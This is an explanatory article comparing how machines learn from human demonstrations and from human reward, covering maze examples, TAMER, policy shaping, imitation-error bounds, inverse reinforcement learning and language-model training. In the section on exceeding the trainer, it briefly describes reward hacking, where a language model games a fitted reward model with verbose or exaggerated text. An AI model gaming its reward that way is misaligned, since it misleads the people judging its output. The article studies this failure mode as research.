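# Learning from human reward and learning from demonstration: what each asks of the trainer, what the trainer can see, and how far the learner can go

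## Showing and judging: two ways for a person to teach a machine

Learning from demonstration and learning from human reward are two ways for a person to teach a machine a behaviour without programming it. In learning from demonstration, the person carries out the task and the machine learns to copy it. In learning from human reward, the machine makes its own attempts, and the person watches and signals approval or disapproval. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes demonstration from advice and feedback on the grounds that only demonstration requires the teacher to carry out the task.

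Both methods have worked on real machines. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a quadrotor that learned to fly down a forest trail using images from cameras on a hiker, each paired with the direction the hiker walked. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours using only positive and negative feedback (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017). Language models often learn from both methods, one after the other. In the standard procedure described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), people first write example answers for the model to reproduce, then compare the model's own answers and pick the better ones.

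Researchers usually call the person the trainer and the machine the learner or the agent.

### A robot on a grid

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) asked people to teach a simulated robot to find the water in a 30-cell maze as fast as possible. They recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. About every 0.8 seconds, the robot tried to move one cell up, down, left or right, and it stayed where it was if it hit a wall. The shortest route from the start to the water took 19 moves. The participants first steered the robot themselves, then gave up the controls and trained it with two keys, one for reward and one for punishment, which the software counted as +1 and −1.

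The steering was only preparation, and the robot learned nothing from it. But a recording of it would have provided the data needed for learning from demonstration, so the same maze can be used for both methods.

The *state* is the situation the learner is in, here the cell where the robot stands. An *action* is one of the choices open to it, here the four moves. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, including states the robot rarely visits. An *episode* is one run from the start to the goal. *Reward* is a number that arrives after an action, and it can come from a line of code or from a person's finger on a key. *Reinforcement learning* is the family of methods that look for a policy which collects as much reward as possible over time. The quantity they maximise is the expected *return*, a sum in which later rewards may count for less:

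return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get.

Suppose a programmer writes a rule that gives −1 for every move except the one that reaches the water, which gives 0. With γ = 1, the 19-move route has a return of −18 and a 25-move route has −24, so the learner should prefer the shorter one. With γ = 0.9, the two returns are about −8.5 and −9.2, which still favours the shorter route, though by less. With γ = 0, the learner is called *myopic* because only the first move counts. Both returns are then −1, so it has no reason to prefer either route.

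If a trainer replaces the rule, pressing "good" after each move towards the water and "bad" after each move away, a myopic learner can do well because the trainer has already looked ahead. The same value of γ can therefore be useless with one source of reward and sensible with another.

### The two teaching loops

When the trainer teaches by showing, they control the robot while the machine records each cell and the move made there as a pair. A perfect run through this maze takes 19 moves, so it produces 19 pairs and leaves ten of the 30 cells unvisited. The algorithm then fits a policy that reproduces the recorded moves and extends to cells the trainer did not visit. Fitting the policy directly to the pairs is called *behavioural cloning*. *Inverse reinforcement learning* first infers a reward that would explain the trainer's moves, then searches for a policy that does well on that reward.

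When the trainer judges, the robot moves under its own policy from the start, badly at first. The software records the cell, the robot's move and whatever the trainer pressed. People react late, so it matches each press to what happened a moment earlier; Knox and Stone assumed a lag of 0.15 to 0.4 seconds. Their algorithm, which builds on their earlier TAMER framework, uses these records to predict how the trainer would reward each move in each cell. The robot chooses its moves using these predictions, which the algorithm keeps updating as the presses come in.

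| | Showing | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the learner during teaching | The trainer | The learner's current policy |
| What the machine records | Situations and the trainer's actions in them | Situations, the learner's own actions and the trainer's verdicts |
| What the algorithm fits | A policy that reproduces the actions, or a reward that explains them | Usually a prediction of the verdicts, which then guides the policy |
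| When the learned policy acts | Usually after teaching ends | Throughout teaching |

The last row requires two measures of performance. *Online* performance is how well the task goes during teaching, and *offline* performance is how well the learned policy does when it runs alone. Knox, Taylor and Stone noted in their 2011 pilot study of the two methods, *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, that the online score in demonstration is the trainer's own.

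Some kinds of teaching do not fit the table neatly. In a *preference comparison*, the trainer watches two attempts and says which was better. This is still judging, although the trainer doesn't grade any single move. Corrective feedback is harder to place. Najar and Chetouani use the term for a signal that indicates both that the learner's last action was wrong and what the right one would have been, so it combines judgment with a little instruction.

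### Skill, sight and the limits of the learner

The two loops ask different things of the trainer, and the comparison between them turns on three questions.

To demonstrate the maze, a person has to get the robot through it, whereas a person judging the robot has to recognise a good move. Zhang and colleagues compare the judge to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful feedback. In an earlier survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Zhang, Torabi and colleagues say the trainer must judge the learner's behaviour accurately. That may be demanding too. Knox and Stone expected human reward to require less expertise and mental effort from the trainer than demonstration, but they labelled this speculation.

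A trainer who presses keys to give reward watches the machine act on its current policy and can respond to its mistakes, while one who demonstrates by steering sees their own driving and may find out only afterwards what the machine has learned from it.

A learner that copies its trainer seems unable to become better than the trainer, but one that learns from the trainer's judgments does not seem to have this limit. Testing this requires first defining what "better" means.

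### What counts as passing the trainer

A trainer usually has in mind both a behaviour, the *intended policy*, and a result it should bring about, the *task objective*. MacGlashan and colleagues define the learner's job as acquiring the intended policy, which they call the target policy. Knox and Stone evaluate their learners on the task objective.

A robot can do well on the task without learning the policy its trainer intended. If the trainer knows only a 21-move route to the water and teaches it, a robot that takes a 19-move route instead has failed to learn the intended policy but has done better on the task objective. Knox and Stone point out that if the 21-move route is blocked, a learner that has learned only the route will have difficulty, whereas one that has learned the goal can look for another way to reach it.

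The algorithm directly optimises a *learning objective*, such as the discounted sum of the trainer's key presses. The designer chooses this objective in the hope that maximising it will also serve the task, but Knox and Stone stress that a learner can do very well on its learning objective and badly on the task.

"Exceeding the trainer" can accordingly mean three things.

One way a learner can surpass its trainer is to score higher on the task than the trainer could. Anyone can check this by counting the moves taken to reach the water or the points earned in a video game, without knowing what the trainer wanted.

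A learner can also do better than its trainer by the trainer's own standard. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, define this precisely for demonstrations. They assume that the demonstrator is pursuing some true reward R\*, perhaps without much success, and write J(π|R\*) for the expected return of a policy π under that reward. The learned policy outperforms the demonstrator if its J is higher than the average return of the demonstrations, and it outperforms the best demonstration if its J is higher than the highest return among them. These two thresholds can be far apart. If a trainer who cares only about speed steers the robot to the water in 21, 25 and 29 moves, a robot that needs 23 beats the average of 25 but not the trainer's best run. Researchers who claim that an imitator outdid its demonstrator should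 therefore state which comparison they mean.

The remaining sense is departing from what the trainer wanted. Liu and colleagues give a formal version for language models. Let u(x, y) be the true usefulness of answer y to prompt x, which nobody observes directly, and let r̂(x, y) be a *reward model*, a function fitted to predict people's judgements. Training pushes the language model towards answers with a high r̂. *Reward hacking* occurs when those answers do not have a correspondingly high u. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, long-winded and stylistically exaggerated text that scores well under the reward model but that people judge to be poor.

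The maze example shows how the three senses differ. Suppose the 19-move route crosses a wet patch of floor, the trainer wants the robot to stay dry, and the dry route takes 23 moves. The trainer steers clumsily, taking 27 moves and touching the wet patch once. A robot that takes 23 dry moves is faster than the trainer and does better by the trainer's own standard. One that takes 27 dry moves is no faster but still does better by that standard. One that goes through the water in 19 moves is the fastest but departs from what the trainer wanted, and an experimenter who recorded only the number of moves would rate it the most successful.

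When a benchmark has a built-in score, researchers can take that score to be R\*, so doing better on the task is by definition doing better by the trainer's standard. A trainer at home who cares about wet floors has no such score, so the two can differ.

### Reward from a person and reward from a program

The −1 per move and the press of a key both count as reward in the formula for return. They behave quite differently.

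Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two examples of reward that a program computes. A model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 gets 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. A model asked for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number gets 1 if the code passes unit tests, which check its outputs on known inputs, such as 55 for input 10. Lambert compares these with a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no definitive right answer and must be scored by judging clarity and helpfulness.

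*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends programmed reward wherever the task allows it. A program returns the same score every time with almost no computation, while a reward model is an approximation with errors that the policy can exploit. Programs can be exploited too. A function that stored the answers 0, 1 and 55 would pass all three of those Fibonacci tests without computing anything. But anyone can spot that problem by reading the tests, and problems in a reward model are much harder to spot. Although a computer produces the reward model's score, the score estimates human opinion, so it counts as human reward.

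People also reward the same action inconsistently. MacGlashan and colleagues asked participants to train a virtual dog to cross a grid quickly without stepping on green cells. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and had it behave accordingly for two episodes. In the third episode, every dog followed the same scripted path, which was safe but slower than necessary. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. For the first step of that episode, the average rating was 9.8 for bad dogs, −18.3 for alright dogs and −10.8 for good dogs. Ratings varied a lot within each group, but the difference between the bad dogs and the others was statistically clear. The participants seem to have been rating improvement. A programmed reward that depended only on the cell and the move would have been the same for every dog.

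People also tend to give more praise than criticism. Knox and Stone reviewed two earlier experiments and found that 45 of 46 trainers had given more positive reward than negative, including trainers whose learners were playing Tetris very badly. An algorithm that treats this feedback as ordinary reward, with a discount factor γ close to 1, may learn to walk in circles collecting approval because that earns more reward than reaching the goal and ending the episode.

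Liu and colleagues observe that the main problem with human judgements is estimating what people want from noisy and conflicting evidence. Programmed reward from an automatic checker is a cleaner signal, but successes may be so rare that the learner struggles to find any, and the checker usually measures only a narrow part of what makes an answer good.

Findings about one kind of reward therefore cannot be applied to the other without separate evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite a program that learned Go from scratch and outplayed an earlier one that had started by imitating expert human moves. This is strong evidence of how far a learner can get when the rules of the game decide who won, but very little evidence of how far the same learner would get on a person's approval. The distinction is harder to keep with current language models, because the reasoning models that Lambert describes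 train on large amounts of both kinds of reward, and a gain in ability does not by itself show which of the two produced it.

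## How a learner turns demonstrations into a policy

Behavioural cloning fits a policy directly to the trainer's recorded actions, while inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward that would explain those actions and then derives a policy from it. With either method the learner has to generalise, because a teacher cannot demonstrate the right behaviour for every situation a robot might meet (Chernova and Thomaz, *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, 2014).

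### Copying the actions

Suppose the trainer gives n demonstrations of T steps each. Write sᵢₜ for the state at step t of demonstration i, aᵢₜ for the trainer's action there, and π(a | s) for the probability that policy π picks action a in state s. Maximum likelihood selects the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable. This is the policy with the smallest *log-loss*:

L(π) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

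If the trainer moved right in some cell of the maze and the policy gives "right" a probability of 0.9 there, that pair adds about 0.11 to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6, so the loss rises sharply when the policy nearly rules out something the trainer did. When the action is a quantity such as a steering angle, programmers often minimise the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values instead.

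A lookup table could reproduce one run through the maze perfectly by storing its 19 moves, but it would have no move for the cells the trainer never entered. A neural network or a linear formula produces a move for those cells based on how closely they resemble the recorded ones, and that move may or may not be sensible.

Language models learn from text in the same way. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) is a special case of behavioural cloning. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, is therefore behavioural cloning.

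### One mistake leads to another

A policy can predict the trainer's actions very well and still fail at the task. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a learner that steered a car in a video game from images of the screen. A simple linear formula predicted the human driver's steering well, and it did about as well on images held back from training as on the training images. Yet the car failed three or four times per lap, and adding more recordings never fixed this.

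Each action the learner takes affects what it sees next, which violates the assumption in ordinary supervised learning that predictions don't influence later inputs. If the learner is driving a car, a small steering error takes the car away from the middle of the road, where the human driver had kept it. The next image is unlike most of the training images, so another error is more likely, and the car drifts further. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) traces the first observation of this effect to Dean Pomerleau, who trained a neural network to steer a real vehicle in the late 1980s.

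Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of running policy π for T steps. Let π\* be the trainer's policy, and let ε be the rate at which the learner's action differs from the trainer's, averaged over the states that the trainer visits. Then

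J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

The derivation is short if the trainer always acts the same way in a given state. Until its first mistake, the learner passes through the same states as the trainer would. If εₜ is its error rate at step t, the probability that it makes its first mistake at that step is therefore at most εₜ. After that, its behavior can't be predicted from the recordings, so the derivation assumes the worst case, a cost of 1 on every remaining step, which adds up to at most T. Summing over all the steps gives an extra cost of at most T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T). The error rates average ε, so their sum is Tε and the extra cost is at most T²ε.

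With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner has at most a 10% chance of making any mistake, and a mistake can add up to 100 to the total cost, so the expected extra cost can be as high as 10. If each mistake added one unit and had no further consequences, the expected extra cost would be Tε, or 0.1. Doubling the task's length raises these figures to 40 and 0.2.

The bound is a worst case, but some problems reach it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which the learner's total cost is (1 − εT)J(π\*) + T²ε. A learner would have exactly this cost if it went wrong on the first step with probability εT, incurred the full cost T whenever it did, and otherwise matched the trainer. They also cite a sequence-prediction problem in which the learner trains on the correct previous item but uses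 its own previous output when tested. With the same ε and T, their formula for that problem gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

The extra cost of a learner's mistakes depends largely on how easy they are to undo. Let u be the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the trainer takes over straight afterwards. In the maze, a wrong move puts the robot at most one cell off the route, and a competent person can bring it back with one more move, so u is 2. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most uTε, which here is 0.2. But in this bound ε is the error rate in the states the *learner* visits, and behavioural cloning only keeps errors low in the states the trainer visited. The learner may therefore fail to recover from a mistake that the trainer could easily correct, because it never saw a correction. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, addresses this by having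 the trainer give the right action in states the learner has reached.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

The T²ε bound takes the error rate as given and leaves open how small that rate becomes as the trainer provides more data. Foster, Block and Misra answered this in 2024 for policies trained with the log-loss, and Rohatgi and colleagues restate the result. It concerns the probability distribution over whole runs, from the first state to the last action. With probability at least 1 − δ,

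D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where D is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, here between the learner's runs and the trainer's. Π is the set of policies that the program searches, |Π| is the number of policies in it, and n is the number of complete demonstrations. The length of the task, T, does not appear.

With a million candidate policies, a thousand demonstrations and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.037. If the trainer always acts the same way in a given state, the learner has at most a 3.7% chance of ever departing from the trainer's choices during a run, regardless of its length. If the trainer's choices vary, the guarantee is weaker, and the learner's expected result is at most D, or 0.19, below the trainer's on any score between 0 and 1 for the whole run.

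This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's argument, which multiplies T by the chance of making at least one mistake during the run. The log-probabilities of the individual actions add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence of choices, so minimising the log-loss directly limits that chance. Longer tasks also supply more state-action pairs per demonstration. Foster and colleagues found that squared error and a simple count of wrong actions lack this advantage, even under the same favourable assumptions.

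The total loss can still grow with T when every step adds its own loss. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) then gives bounds of roughly T log|Π|/n for a trainer who always takes the same action in a given state and T√(log|Π|/n) for one who does not. Both bounds are proportional to T rather than T², so the bound on average loss per step stays constant as T grows.

The result holds only if the trainer's policy is among the candidates in Π and Π does not grow with the length of the task, as it would if the program fitted a separate policy for every step. The first condition often fails. Bagnell describes a drone that learned from a human pilot to fly between trees. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding another. A pilot can remember the tree, but a policy whose only input is the current image cannot, however many demonstrations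 it is trained on.

When the trainer's policy is missing from Π, the length of the task matters again. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the best policy in Π is at a squared distance d from the trainer's, log-loss training on a task of T steps can return one whose squared distance is on the order of dT. With d = 0.001 and T = 100, training may return a policy at a squared distance of about 0.1, even though Π contains one at 0.001. Any method that adds up a loss for each step has this weakness in the worst case. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid it, but the known method for doing so is impractically slow. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can eliminate the growth with T for one simple family of sequence models.

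*To Distill or Decide?* (2025), which studied tasks where the learner cannot observe the full state, found that the errors of behavioural cloning depended strongly on the length of the task. Earlier experiments on similar tasks had found little dependence, but in those the learner could represent the expert's policy. The 2025 paper suggests that a mismatch between the expert and the policies available to the learner may be a more fundamental cause than a shortage of data.

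### Steering wheels and robot arms

The log-loss result also relies on the learner being able to match the trainer's action exactly. That is realistic when the actions are four moves on a grid or a fixed list of tokens. But a steering angle can take any value in a range, so the learner will nearly always be slightly off, and almost every step would count as an error.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An error of 0.001 that doubles at each step passes 1 after ten steps. This can happen even when the trainer acts smoothly and predictably and the physical system is stable, so that disturbances die away if nobody touches the controls. The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. The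 trainer's way of controlling each system would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would imitate the trainer poorly. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the trainer well enough will therefore go wrong in at least one of them.

They also ran a simulation on a system built to be difficult in this way. A policy fitted by squared error drifted badly. A *diffusion policy*, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better. It improved further with *action chunking*, in which the robot chooses several actions at a time and carries them out without checking the state in between. Applying no control or random control produced larger errors at first but ended up better than every learned policy, because those errors did not accumulate. Because the system was built to defeat imitation, the results are little evidence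 of how often real robots run into this problem, but they do suggest why diffusion policies and action chunking are popular in robotics.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports a common explanation that chunking helps because a robot that commits to several actions at once makes fewer decisions, and so has fewer chances to make a mistake. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) offers a different explanation. In the setting it analyses, the error of a policy that looks only at the current state can grow as 2ᵀ over T steps, while chunks of k actions limit the growth to about (k + 1)^(T/k), provided the policy fits the trainer well over the whole chunk. For 20 steps and chunks of five, the limit is a factor of about 1,296 instead of about a million. A policy that decides at every step but uses an older state gets the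 same reduction. The benefit therefore seems to come from predicting actions from past states, and making fewer decisions may not be necessary.

Another remedy is to divide the range of actions into a finite set of values, so that the learner can match the trainer's choice exactly. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* analyses this approach, which replaces some of the imitation error with rounding error. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the physical system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error.

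### Inferring what the trainer wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would make the trainer's behaviour a good choice. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate this with motorway driving. A driver weighs the distance to the car in front, speed, choice of lane and much else. Most competent drivers could demonstrate this, but few could write down the weights, and Abbeel and Ng say they could not do so confidently themselves.

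They assume that the designer knows which features of a state matter but not how much each matters. The reward is then a weighted sum, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w holds the unknown weights. A policy's *feature expectations*, written μ(π), are the sum of the features over a run, discounted by γ and averaged over runs. The policy's expected return is therefore w · μ(π).

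In the maze, let the features be the number of moves and the number of wet cells, and ignore discounting. A trainer steers the robot along the 23-move dry route, although a 19-move route through one wet cell is available. If each move carries a penalty of 1 and each wet cell an added penalty of p, the dry route has a return of −23 and the wet one −19 − p. The dry route has the higher return for any p above 4, so a penalty of 5 explains the trainer's choice as well as a penalty of 10 or 1,000.

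The difference matters once the maze changes. Suppose someone blocks part of the dry route, so that staying dry now takes 27 moves, for a return of −27. With a penalty of 5, the robot should go through the water, which returns −24. With a penalty of 10, the water route returns −29, so the robot should stay dry. The learner cannot tell from the demonstration which of these the trainer would want.

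This ambiguity arises for any policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They always include a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all policies equally good. Bagnell adds that the trainer may not be optimising any simple reward.

Abbeel and Ng avoid the problem by matching feature expectations. A robot that takes 23 moves and stays dry earns what the trainer earned, whatever the value of p. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the trainer beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the collection, and repeats until the margin falls below a chosen tolerance. At that point, at least one policy in the collection does as well as the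 trainer, within the tolerance, under the trainer's true reward, even though the weights may still be wrong.

In one experiment, one of the two authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The learned policies reproduced all five. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The learned policy also stayed in the middle lane throughout, but the inferred weights included a small positive reward for collisions, to which the driver had been indifferent. This error is consistent with the guarantee, which covers the learner's behaviour but not the inferred weights.

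*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents a probabilistic alternative that allows for trainers who sometimes choose badly. As Bagnell explains it, the probability that the trainer takes a route falls exponentially with the route's total cost. The trainer's lapses then help the learner estimate the penalty p. If only the two original routes exist and the trainer takes the dry one nine times in ten, the estimate is about 6.2.

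### What the learner gains from a reward

A reward applies in places the trainer never went. If the robot slips off the demonstrated route, a policy fitted to actions has no demonstrated action to copy, but a learner with a reward can work out the best way to continue. Bagnell argues that rewards and costs generalise more broadly than policies, citing Crusher, an off-road robot that travelled 0.5 to 10 kilometres between waypoints chosen by people. A person drove it across representative terrain, and an algorithm learned how costly each kind of ground was. Wherever the robot's planned path differed from the driver's, the algorithm raised the cost of ground that only the plan crossed and lowered the cost of ground that only the driver crossed. The robot could then plan routes over land that nobody had driven.

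Abbeel and Ng tested their reward-learning algorithm against methods that copy the expert, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. Their algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying methods needed. But the comparison favoured their algorithm, which could use an exact solver with a model of how the grid worked. One copying method acted at random in any cell the expert had not visited in the demonstrations, and two others had to use the same rule throughout a region.

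The main drawback of this approach is that the learner needs a model of its surroundings or a chance to practise in them. Zhang and colleagues note that most such algorithms must also solve a complete reinforcement learning problem every time they revise the reward. But practice exposes the learner to the states its own actions lead to, so its policies are often more robust than cloned ones.

### What a demonstration leaves out

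A trainer may take the dry route because they dislike wet floors or because they didn't notice the shortcut, and a recording of the route doesn't show which. A learner that copies actions doesn't need the reason until the maze changes, but one that infers a reward has to account for the choice using whatever features and assumptions its designer supplied.

The recording also doesn't show how bad the other actions would have been. Suppose the trainer turns right at a junction with a wall on one side and a steep drop on the other. Two policies each turn right with probability 0.9, but otherwise one bumps into the wall and the other goes over the edge. Both have the same log-loss at that junction. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, observe that earlier interactive methods didn't use such differences either, even though the trainer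 was there to correct the learner. Their extension adds an estimate of how badly the task would go if the trainer took over after each action, which Bagnell loosely describes as how hard it would be for the teacher to recover from the learner's mistake. Estimating this can take considerably more data and computation.

Demonstrations often don't show how to recover from errors, and skilled trainers are the least likely to show it. A driver who never leaves the middle of the lane records no examples of returning to it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behavioural cloning avoids severe compounding of errors if the demonstrations cover a sufficiently spread-out range of states and the trainer's policy corrects disturbances. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also focuses on how trainers collect the data, because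 changing the learning algorithm alone cannot remove the exponential growth in error. Pomerleau had already tried something similar with his self-steering vehicle, adding artificially generated examples to the human driver's recordings.

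## How a learner turns human reward into a policy

A demonstrated action shows the learner what the trainer would do, but a press of the "good" key is harder to interpret. The trainer may mean that the action was the best available, that it was acceptable, or that it was better than what the learner usually does. The main algorithms for learning from human reward make different assumptions about what the trainer means, so the same presses can produce different policies.

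### TAMER

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, treats each press as the trainer's overall judgment of an action. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed it for learners that get no programmed reward. They write H(s, a) for the reward the trainer would give for action a in state s. The learner estimates this reward as Ĥ(s, a) by repeating three steps.

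The learner starts by working out which action the trainer was responding to. This is easy in Tetris, where the agent places less than one piece per second. It is harder in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one of them. The car chooses a new action about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can react. Knox and Stone assume that each reward is aimed at a single action, and they model the trainer's reaction time with a probability distribution. An action's *credit* is the probability that the trainer was responding to it.

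For Mountain Car, the researchers assumed that the delay between an action and the trainer's press was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Suppose a press arrives just as an action ends. That action began only 0.15 seconds ago, so it gets no credit. The action before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago, and 0.10 seconds of that falls within the 0.4-second window between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds ago, so its credit is 0.10/0.4, or 0.25. The two actions before that each fall entirely within the window, so each gets 0.15/0.4, or 0.375.

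The second step is regression. The program describes each state and action by a list of features, f(s, a), and predicts the reward as a weighted sum, Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a). When a press of value h arrives, it averages the features of the recent actions, using their credits c as weights, and corrects w in proportion to the error:

F = Σ c f(s, a)

w ← w + α (h − w · F) F

Here α is a small step size. In the simplest case, each state-action pair has its own weight, starting at zero. With α = 0.2 and a press of +1, the predictions for the three credited actions rise to 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075. Knox and Stone used features that many states share, so praise for one placement of a Tetris piece also raised the prediction for similar placements. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay the same, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped because the policy is already good enough.

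In the third step, the learner takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It does not explore deliberately. If it keeps choosing a bad action, the trainer keeps punishing it, and eventually that action's predicted reward falls below another's. The learner then tries the other action. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in both tasks, but they point out that it fails if the trainer doesn't know about a good action.

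### Why a verdict needs no looking ahead

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. A program that gets a reward only when it reaches the water has to work out which of its earlier moves deserve credit. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer removes most of this problem, because the trainer sees the move, considers where it will lead, and responds within a moment.

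A TAMER learner is therefore myopic. Knox and Stone say that adding up future presses would be unnecessary computation, because H already defines a policy. Even if the estimate Ĥ is inaccurate, the learner chooses as the trainer would want as long as Ĥ ranks the actions in each state in the same order as H. Later versions of TAMER do look ahead, but MacGlashan and colleagues note that they need a model of the environment and special treatment of how episodes end.

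The argument depends on the trainer being able to judge an action almost immediately. A trainer who can't see part of the behaviour, or can't foresee its results, can't judge it in time. Knox and Stone left tasks with this problem to future work.

In the TAMER experiments, nine people trained agents to play Tetris and 19 trained agents for Mountain Car. The Tetris agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. An earlier method that learned from the game's own score cleared 5 lines at that stage and about 50 after 120 games. A genetic algorithm eventually reached 586,103 lines, but it needed 3,000 games and had learned nothing in the first 500. The TAMER trainers had two practice runs before the one that counted, and the figures for the other methods came from earlier papers, so small differences would mean little, but these are large. The gap was narrower in Mountain Car,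 where TAMER agents did better on average than one version of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm throughout. They beat another version for the first five episodes and were about level with it after that. Human reward led to a decent policy much sooner, but in Tetris the best programs trained on the game's score ended up far ahead.

### Policy shaping: the press as a noisy label

The learner may not need to predict approval as a number. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues treat each press as evidence about whether an action is optimal in a given state. They assume that the trainer knows the answer, but that slips and other noise make the press match it only with probability C. If C were 0.5, the presses would be no better than coin flips.

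Suppose an action has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, the probability of those labels is Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ. If it isn't, the probability is (1 − C)ʳCʷ. Starting from even odds and writing Δ for r − w, Bayes' rule gives

P(optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 3, this is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.985. A single "right" label gives 0.8, and three more "wrong" labels than "right" ones give 0.015. With C = 0.5, the result is always 0.5, so the trainer's labels have no effect.

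The formula depends only on the difference between the number of "right" and "wrong" labels. Ten "right" labels and seven "wrong" ones also give 0.985, even though a trainer who is right 80% of the time would rarely contradict themselves so often. The formula doesn't account for this because it takes C as known and treats every label as independent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues acknowledge in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that independence is only an approximation, since a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again.

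Griffith and colleagues also give a version for trainers who have exactly one action in mind. The score of action a is C raised to the power of its own Δ, multiplied by (1 − C) raised to the sum of the Δs of all the other actions. If the robot has four possible moves and the trainer has labelled only "move right", with Δ = 3, that move scores 0.512 and the others score 0.008 each. Scaling the scores to add up to 1 gives moving right a probability of 0.955. This is lower than 0.985 because each of the four moves starts with a probability of one in four.

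The method is meant for a learner that also gets programmed reward. It multiplies the action probabilities from the learner's own experience by those from the trainer's labels. If experience gives "right" a probability of 0.3 and "left" 0.7, and the labels give 0.8 and 0.2, the products are 0.24 and 0.14, so the learner moves right with probability 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. Labels from a trainer with C close to 0.5 hardly change the result, while many consistent labels from a reliable trainer override experience.

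Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated trainer. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the result without any feedback and 1 is the maximum possible. With perfect labels after every action, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of three methods that turned labels into numerical rewards scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the trainer labelled only half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping still scored higher in Frogger (0.22 to 0.09) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 to 0.25). The tests favoured policy shaping, because the researchers gave it the true value of C but kept the other methods on settings tuned for perfect labels.

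The true C of a real person is unknown, so Cederborg and colleagues set it to 0.7. They collected labels from 26 people who watched recorded games of Pac-Man. A learner using those labels averaged 462 points on one board and 413 on another, compared with 426 and 354 for a learner without a trainer. With labels from a simulated trainer, the averages were 444 and 372. The simulated trainer used a single winning strategy and penalized any departure from it, whereas people accepted several good ways of playing.

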